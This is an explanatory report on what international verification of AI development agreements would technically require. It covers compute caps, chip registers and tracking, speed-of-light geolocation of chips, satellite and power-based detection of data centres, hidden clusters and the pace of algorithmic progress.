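# What international verification of AI development and safety commitments technically requires

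## What would inspectors have to check?

International verification of AI commitments is the checking that states would do on one another after agreeing to limit, test or declare advanced AI development. Methods could range from satellite photography to inspections inside server halls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an arms control agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, as a precedent. Under that treaty, inspectors could wait at the gate of a former missile plant, weigh any vehicle large enough to hold a missile and in some cases x-ray it. An inspector at the gate of a data centre would have much less evidence. Power draw, heat and network traffic give clues, but a hall of processors training a forbidden model can look a lot like one answering customers'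 questions.

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it. Running a finished model to get outputs is called inference. Developers usually train a model in a long first stage on a very large body of data, then adapt it in a shorter stage called post-training.

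Training and inference both consist of huge amounts of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This arithmetic runs on specialised processors called AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. To add up chips of different types, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues define as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

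### Why inspectors would watch chips

A model also needs data and algorithms, which a verifier could in principle try to track. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues prefer chips because physical objects are easier to control. Stored data and code take up almost no space. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also considered electricity but set it aside because so much else uses it. AI chips are expensive and have few other uses, frontier development takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

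Focusing on AI chips has drawbacks. Harack and colleagues point out that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips. An agreement might therefore have to cover some of these cards too, or limit their AI performance in hardware. Computing power is also only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what governments worry about. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do.

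### The promises at issue

Most of the commitments that states might want to check are of four kinds. A cap on training size forbids runs above a compute threshold, so the verifier needs a count of FLOP and some confidence that no run was left out. A duty to test before deployment requires a developer to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The verifier must also know that the deployed model is the one that was tested. A duty to declare large runs requires only honest reports, so the main difficulty is detecting omissions. A halt forbids further development, or further large-scale use, of some class of models.

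Baker and colleagues add rules on sharing a leading model with other countries and on restricting military models. They argue that much of the work is the same for every rule, because verifiers have to find out which models, data and code went into the large computations and then run the tests that the rule requires. They also warn that a technical rule can miss its purpose, since a model could be dangerous even if a verifier proved that its training run stayed under the limit.

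As of late November 2026, public accounts of the understandings on AI between the United States and China, the two states at the centre of most proposals, describe no way to check any of them. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump then announced "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, without details of what they would be or how they would apply. The most definite promise is that no major military operation should start without human involvement, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve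 humans, Bessent says* reports from the US Treasury secretary's account. Neither side has explained how that would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a voluntary arrangement between the US government and American companies. In the opinion piece *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin note that it commits the signatories to identify and fix security problems but does not require them to report anything to regulators. It also seems to leave most safety testing to the laboratories. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities either, so the US government would struggle to give China information that it does not collect. Lee and Hedlin expect binding,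 verifiable agreements to take a long time.

### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of what inspectors would have to check. They assume that the inspected party (the state or firm whose compliance is in question) first declares its large stocks of chips and what it does with them. The verifier then has to establish that the declarations are true and complete, and that what they describe is allowed. They divide this work into four subgoals.

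Inspectors would have to check that the inspected party did the declared work as claimed. If a company reports that certain code and data produced a certain model, inspectors need evidence that this computation, and not some other, produced the model's weights. They would also have to check that declared models have the properties the rule requires, because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. For example, a developer might openly report a deployment and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. Finally, inspectors would have to establish that known data centres do no undeclared work and that nobody is hiding enough chips to matter, including chips that one owner has scattered over many sites.

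If all the declared large-scale work complies with the rules and there is no undeclared large-scale work, then all large-scale work complies. But a cheat needs to get past only one of the four checks and will pick the easiest. If a regime would catch 95% of violations at three of the checks and 30% at the fourth, its real detection rate is about 30%. Baker and colleagues mention one exception, a cheat who spreads violations over several checks so that each is too small to be noticed. They propose setting the threshold for each check lower than the threshold for the agreement as a whole, perhaps at half.

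For the actual checking they propose six "layers", largely independent families of methods. A full version of any one layer could in principle cover all four subgoals:

- security features inside AI chips, which record or vouch for what the chips run;
- network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing between chips;
- analog sensors, such as power meters, whose readings can expose a false account of the work;
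- whistleblower programmes for staff who know of a violation;
- interviews with personnel;
- each state's own intelligence gathering.

States could start on the last three with little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until substantial research and engineering has been done. Many of the devices do not exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to break them.

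### A draft treaty as a test case

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement is far more drastic than anything governments are discussing, and they say the political will for it does not exist. It is useful here because they wrote it out article by article, with numbers, so readers can see what each provision depends on.

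The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto. No one could carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training on a model that predates the agreement. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

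To make this enforceable, any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. States would have 120 days to find and list such clusters and move them into declared facilities. After that, they would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. The authors call all their numbers guesses that need more study.

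The limit of 16 H100s comes from the compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore do small experiments freely, but a banned run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would run into the limit.

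### The assumptions underneath

Each of Baker and colleagues' four subgoals rests on the assumption that it can be achieved. Two more assumptions come from the decision to monitor chips and the need for instruments that rivals will accept.

1. Verifiers can find all the chips that matter. If they cannot, a cap, a halt and a duty to declare all fail, because a violator can use chips that nobody knows about.
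2. The amount of computing tracks what a model can do. If it does not, developers can keep to a cap or a declaration threshold exactly and still produce dangerous models beneath it.
3. A verifier can confirm that a declared training run happened as declared. If not, a developer can under-report a run to fit a cap, or present one model for testing and deploy another.
4. A verifier can rule out undeclared work on known chips. If not, caps and declarations fail, and a halt survives only in the crude form of switching the chips off.
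5. Rival states can both trust the measuring equipment. If they cannot, the three technical layers produce evidence that only one side believes, and verification falls back on people and espionage.
6. One state can rely on another's model evaluations. If not, a duty to test before deployment has little force, although a plain cap on FLOP could stand.

Scher and colleagues' ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP depends on some of these assumptions much more than others. Its weakest point is probably the search for chips. They think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are likely to be relatively easy. They say it is unclear how hard the search would be at 1,000 chips, and they expect it to become quite difficult below 100. At the speed per chip in their own arithmetic, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 would do so in four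 months. A banned run could therefore use a data centre too small for them to be confident of finding it. Sales records, compulsory reporting and police work would make hidden chips easier to find, but only where the government in question wants them found. Scher and colleagues concede that a state could sabotage its own search, and in that case they rely on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections.

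A ceiling on training computing also limits capability less as training becomes more efficient. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years, a model that once took 9 × 10^24 FLOP would fit under the ceiling. Its proposal therefore restricts research as well, including work on more efficient training and on ways to spread training over unmonitored sites. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what researchers are working on, which they cannot learn by counting chips. The proposed checks are interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, on the argument that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

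The draft's checks are stronger for declared training runs. Inspectors would see the code and data beforehand and could ask for copies of the model as training proceeds, so a developer that reported a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP as 10^23 would have to deceive inspectors on site. Undeclared training is harder to detect, because the draft lets data centres keep running existing models for customers on chips that could also train new ones. One suggestion is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a cluster with slow links could serve a model but not train one. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

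That fallback also helps if the monitoring equipment isn't trusted. Scher and colleagues believe that chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring, so their draft starts with inspectors permanently on site and leaves better devices for later. The draft relies least on evaluations. It provides for tests of medium-sized models, and worrying results could lead to a pause in a training run or lower thresholds. Unreliable tests would make these warnings less reliable, but the ban itself is based on the number of computing operations.

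The treaty's proposed ceiling, however, is below the scale these methods were designed for. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for "large-scale" computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling. Baker and colleagues do not claim that their methods would catch much smaller violations, and they doubt that analog sensors would, since a small job could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

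### What states could verify now, and later

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues asked which agreements could be verified immediately and which could be verified after five years of serious effort. They made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. First, developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter as well as large ones. Second, algorithms may improve fast, allowing developers to build far more capable models with the same amount of computing. Third, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. Fourth, future treaties may need to govern even that secret work in detail, so verification has to expose violations while protecting secrets.

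| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Joint work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
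| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that the sending state must be able to accept the risk that the recipient misuses what it gets. These are the authors' judgements, not trial results. The row on data centres is the one that matters for caps, tests, declarations and halts, and the "yes" in its last column assumes a political effort that Harack and colleagues call indispensable. More recently, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and called for more research and testing before the two countries could settle on arrangements acceptable to both.

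Harack and colleagues' "no" for data centres in 2025 seems to conflict with Scher and colleagues' belief, stated four months later, that their draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. Much of the difference seems to come from how much intrusion each group assumes. Scher and colleagues' draft would put foreign inspectors in data centres, give them supervised access to training code and data, and shut down anything that cannot be verified. It allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, at some risk to the agreement. Harack and colleagues want a system that military and intelligence users could accept without exposing what they compute, and no such system existed in 2025. Scher and colleagues also try to ban research that would lead to rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across scattered sites, while Harack and colleagues assume that both may happen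 and plan for them.

Military uses get the worst long-term rating in the table because weapons are mobile and secret, and states are least willing to let inspectors examine them. The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement in military decisions is close to this category.

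## Can all the chips that matter be found?

A cap on training restrains only the chips that the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a hardware-based agreement into three problems: getting newly made chips into monitored facilities, finding existing chips outside them, and stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work. For each problem, the paper examines how small a facility can get before the known methods stop working. It concludes that the methods for finding hidden chips fail first.

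### New chips

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds it data quickly, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield.

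This concentration makes tracking feasible. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record each chip as it is made and follow it through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. By default, the parties would not let chips or chipmaking machines leave the regime, and they would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. As a last resort, they could stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work almost regardless of how small a dangerous cluster becomes, because inspectors follow every chip individually. They concede that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier when a violator needs fewer.

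Of eight proposals for international agreements, seven would keep a register of chip locations and six would track production. Only three provide for inspections inside chip factories, so the others would probably have to rely on manufacturers' figures.

Tracking gets harder if production spreads. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Chinese plants would not necessarily be hidden, but inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and probably not for some years. A secret plant for simpler chips might become feasible later, although it would still be larger and easier to spot than the hidden data centres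 that could use its chips.

### Following a chip after it is sold

The best evidence on tracking chips after sale comes from American export controls, which try to keep certain chips out of China. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through a few large distributors that supply a much bigger and looser network of resellers. An auditor could check the contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records for a random sample of chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies.

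Avellar and Grunewald rate physical inspections as highly effective but expensive. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers in place of equipment that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the machines actually run.

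A cheaper option than sending inspectors is for the US government to pick serial numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If an owner has diverted 5% of its chips, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing. The burden on owners seems small, because data centres already replace broken chips. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. But the government would need a register of chips to sample from and staff who could recognise fakes.

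### What a response time proves

Advanced AI chips can also provide evidence of their own location. Each contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use to sign a message, proving which chip sent it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a verifier could use this key to check a chip's location. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply.

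No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so if the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the challenge is sent, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres. The true distance is usually much shorter, because light in optical fibre moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

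Suppose an owner has registered a chip as being in Singapore, where there is a landmark. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through fibre. A reply after 5 milliseconds therefore rules Shenzhen out. A reply after 40 milliseconds can't distinguish the two cities, because it only places the chip within 6,000 kilometres of the landmark. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each, with the chip's maximum distance as the radius, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

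*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to rented chips, for customers who don't want to take a cloud provider's word for where the hardware is. It rejects any claimed location outside the overlap, and its bound is deliberately conservative. Other methods look for the most likely location given all the estimated distances, which is more precise but depends on assumptions about normal network speeds. An unusually fast connection can therefore make a chip seem closer than it is. The speed-of-light limit avoids this error because it holds however fast the connection is.

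An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so response times can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. A workable rule would require prompt replies and treat a late or missing one as grounds for an inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) finds that these measurements are typically very imprecise unless a landmark is close by, so the rule would also need many landmarks. For owners who want to keep a chip's location secret, the paper suggests having the chip time the signals itself and report only that it is inside a permitted area.

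The method has several limits. Chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot reply. A reply proves only where the key is, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from another device. Whoever controls a landmark can falsify its timings. A chip in its approved location may still be training a forbidden model for a customer on another continent. For a treaty, the most serious gap is that unregistered chips never receive a challenge, so these checks can show that a known chip is missing but cannot find a hidden stock.

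The technology is fairly close to use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated its feasibility as high and its precision as relatively low, with a timescale of two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think about one year would be enough, and cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have tested a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. These efforts are all aimed at smugglers, and a government that designs its own chips or controls the network around them is much harder to guard against.

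### Counting the chips that already exist

Better tracking does nothing about chips that are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figures. They report that Epoch put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million, traced 15.7 million of these to an owner, and identified facilities housing 15% of the total. All three numbers need careful interpretation.

The 20.2 million are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips at 8-bit precision, where the draft treaty uses 16-bit, and counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s. The total covers sales through 2025 by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It includes chips that buyers had not yet installed, and most of the estimates behind it have 90% intervals that span about a factor of two.

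"Traced" is also too strong a word for the 15.7 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data shows that most of the allocation was inferred from company accounts and analysts' estimates. For example, Nvidia discloses that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. These five held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. That helps identify whom to ask, but nobody has traced the 15.7 million chips to particular buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers only ownership, and a company may keep its chips in another country or rent them to someone else.

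Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million are attributed to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to everyone else. The second group includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support but companies mostly own. Most of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial use. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls its own estimate of the Chinese stock highly variable.

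The 15% is out of date. It seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which reported that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. Epoch AI put its coverage at 26% of the 20.2 million in March 2026. Its *AI data centers* page reported 44% by September, across 86 sites. The latest estimate, in the *Methodology* for its catalogue of sites, is 46% as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

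Epoch, a small research group, tripled its catalogue's coverage in about a year using mostly public sources. The original 15% therefore reflected how far Epoch had looked more than how much can be found. But the catalogue still covers mostly the United States, where companies publicise their projects and local governments put permits online.

### What gives a data centre away

In satellite images, Epoch looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. The first is cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans. The second is rows of backup generators beside the building, and the third is a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid.

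The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing goes on inside. Nearly all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat, so analysts can estimate power from the number and size of the fans, and then estimate the number of chips from the power. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building stated almost exactly the same capacity. Elsewhere, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the figures Epoch had for comparison.

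The method can work in China too. In its *Huawei Horinger* entry, Epoch AI uses satellite images, company statements and data on available chips to estimate the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Coloured smears in the satellite image, which Epoch AI attributes to turning fans, were one sign that a building there was running.

These are very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten asked what remains visible at smaller sizes, assuming that each H100-equivalent adds about one kilowatt.

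| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Typical cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

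A data centre with 10,000 chips looks unusual for its size. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling towers, which just 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have, compared with 43% of larger ones. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on many hospital roofs. One with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

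Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is few enough to check one by one. The estimate for those above 100 kilowatts was 10,000 to 30,000, and far more businesses have a similar load. The verifier also needs the electricity company's help, which a state that is hiding something is unlikely to provide.

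Small projects also leave fewer paper records and have fewer potential whistleblowers than big ones, which need permits, contractors and hundreds of workers, some of whom may talk to the press. Aircraft can record more detail than satellites, but still only of the outside of a building, and they need permission to fly over it. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

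All of these sizes depend on how efficient the chips are. Epoch's figures for Horinger imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 10,000-equivalent site with the same hardware would draw 21 megawatts and be easier to notice. More efficient chips would reduce the power draw and make a site harder to notice.

### How good is the evidence for 10,000?

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts. They base this on a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

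Four sites is a small sample. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results don't show where in that range detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 megawatts, and finding "every site" is much weaker evidence if there were ten than if there were five hundred. They also don't report how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres. Even a low rate of false alarms could leave inspectors with thousands of buildings to visit in a search of a whole country.

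Epoch's experience suggests the figure could be too optimistic. The institute warns that it may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, ten times the supposed limit. Some large sites also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, although Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power. Part of the difference is that Epoch has concentrated on the biggest sites and must first work out where to look, which is harder than recognising a data centre in an image.

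The figure could also be too pessimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on one piece of open research and is not a lower limit on what a verifier could detect. Intelligence agencies might do better, as might a search that combined several independent methods.

### Deliberate concealment

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call this range very uncertain.

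They also offer a rough upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster. Much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner could probably be traced with more work, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. But this bound is weak, because if Epoch's total were just 10% too low, it would miss another two million. The 15.7 million figure is also an estimate of what companies bought, and buyers can transfer chips to others.

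What a hidden cluster could do depends on its speed. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 40% of that is a reasonable guess for what it achieves in training. Ten thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. One thousand chips reach 10^24 in the same time. (At the higher speed that the draft treaty assumes, both take about 12 days.)

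Whether this matters depends on where an agreement sets its ceiling for a training run. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the draft treaty's ceiling is the lowest, at 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25 FLOP, and Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre each propose 10^27.

| Ceiling on a training run | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
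|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

With a limit of 10^27 operations, a verifier does not need to find a cluster of 10,000 chips, which would take eight years to exceed the limit, but it must be able to find one of 100,000. That seems achievable unless a capable state is hiding the chips. With a limit of 10^24, a thousand chips are enough to exceed it, and no method described so far reliably finds a thousand chips, even when nobody is hiding them.

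### Would the search really fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking partly depends on what they count as a solution. They treat the control of new chips as solved because, in the worst case, the parties could stop making them, and the control of monitored chips as solved because someone could cut the power. There is no equivalent last resort for a hidden facility, so the search for such facilities ranks worst. Governments that want to keep using AI would not accept either remedy for long. They would then depend on subtler monitoring methods, which may have their own breaking points.

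The paper also leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, and does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These omissions probably make chip tracking, more than any other method, look easier than it would be. Satellites need no permission, but inspectors in a chip factory need it every day from a government that might prefer not to give it. If either country kept part of its production away from inspectors, tracking would fail for political reasons long before the clusters became too small to detect, and the untracked chips would add to the hidden stock.

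Their claim still seems right for ceilings of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Smaller facilities give off less heat, draw less power and generate less paperwork, and nothing in the evidence suggests a way to find chips that avoids this problem. The case is much weaker for a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, where a refusal to admit inspectors looks like the more immediate danger.

If the parties track all new chips, they only have to search for the old ones once, and the old ones soon become a small part of total capacity. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. If the whole industry kept growing at that rate, chips sold before tracking began would make up about a third of the world's capacity after one year and a ninth after two. States could therefore gain a good deal by starting a chip register before they agree on any limits. But a thousand of the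 old chips could still do 10^24 FLOP in a month for as long as they lasted.

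## Does a limit on computing power track what a model can do?

Proposed agreements usually set their limits in training FLOP, although FLOP counts measure a model's abilities only indirectly. A developer can estimate the total before a run starts, and inspectors can check it against the number of chips and how long they run. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Parties have less to argue about with a numerical limit than with a description of forbidden weapons.

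Training FLOP is a reasonable proxy for capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more computing lets developers train larger models on more data, which do better on many kinds of task. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

A limit on training FLOP works only if three conditions hold. Training a dangerous model must take a lot of computing. That much computing must require a cluster big enough for a verifier to find and monitor. And a model trained below the limit must stay safe, however people later run or modify it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out similar conditions and describes how each could fail.

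### Where the proposals put the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the four proposals that set numerical limits. Some limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. The conversions to H100s below use the chip's peak speed.

| Proposal | Bans runs above | Monitors or licenses runs above | Bans clusters above | Monitors or licenses clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100s |
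| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

The limits in the bans differ by a factor of a thousand, largely because the bans would affect the industry differently. A ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would forbid training that leading developers already do. A ceiling of 10^27 would let them increase training compute about tenfold under licence, which would take less than a year and a half at the recent pace.

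Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ceiling low because nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. Their ceiling is slightly below the compute used to train some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). They start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless.

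Limiting a cluster's speed means it takes longer to reach the ceiling on training compute. At a realistic training speed, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow needs about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The largest cluster Aguirre would allow could get there in less than ten months, so his ceiling depends much more on inspectors knowing what the cluster is doing.

Experts also disagree about which computation to count toward a limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some would count only the long first stage of training, while others would include post-training and even inference. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts post-training but not inference.

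### How fast the target moves

As training becomes more efficient, any fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models. This gain in efficiency is usually called algorithmic progress, although better training data may explain much of it.

Most treaty proposals rely on a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell 2.8-fold a year, or by half every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between three- and fourfold, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is the same eight-month halving and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third comes from the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

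Newer estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The highest figure in common use is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and the people who wrote the draft treaty also work. For each score on a set of benchmarks, the analysis picks out models that reached it with less training than any earlier model and fits a line to estimate how quickly the required computing fell. Averaging the slopes, with weights the author admits are subjective, gives a sixtyfold fall each year. The median slope gives only sixteenfold, and the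 author expects about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

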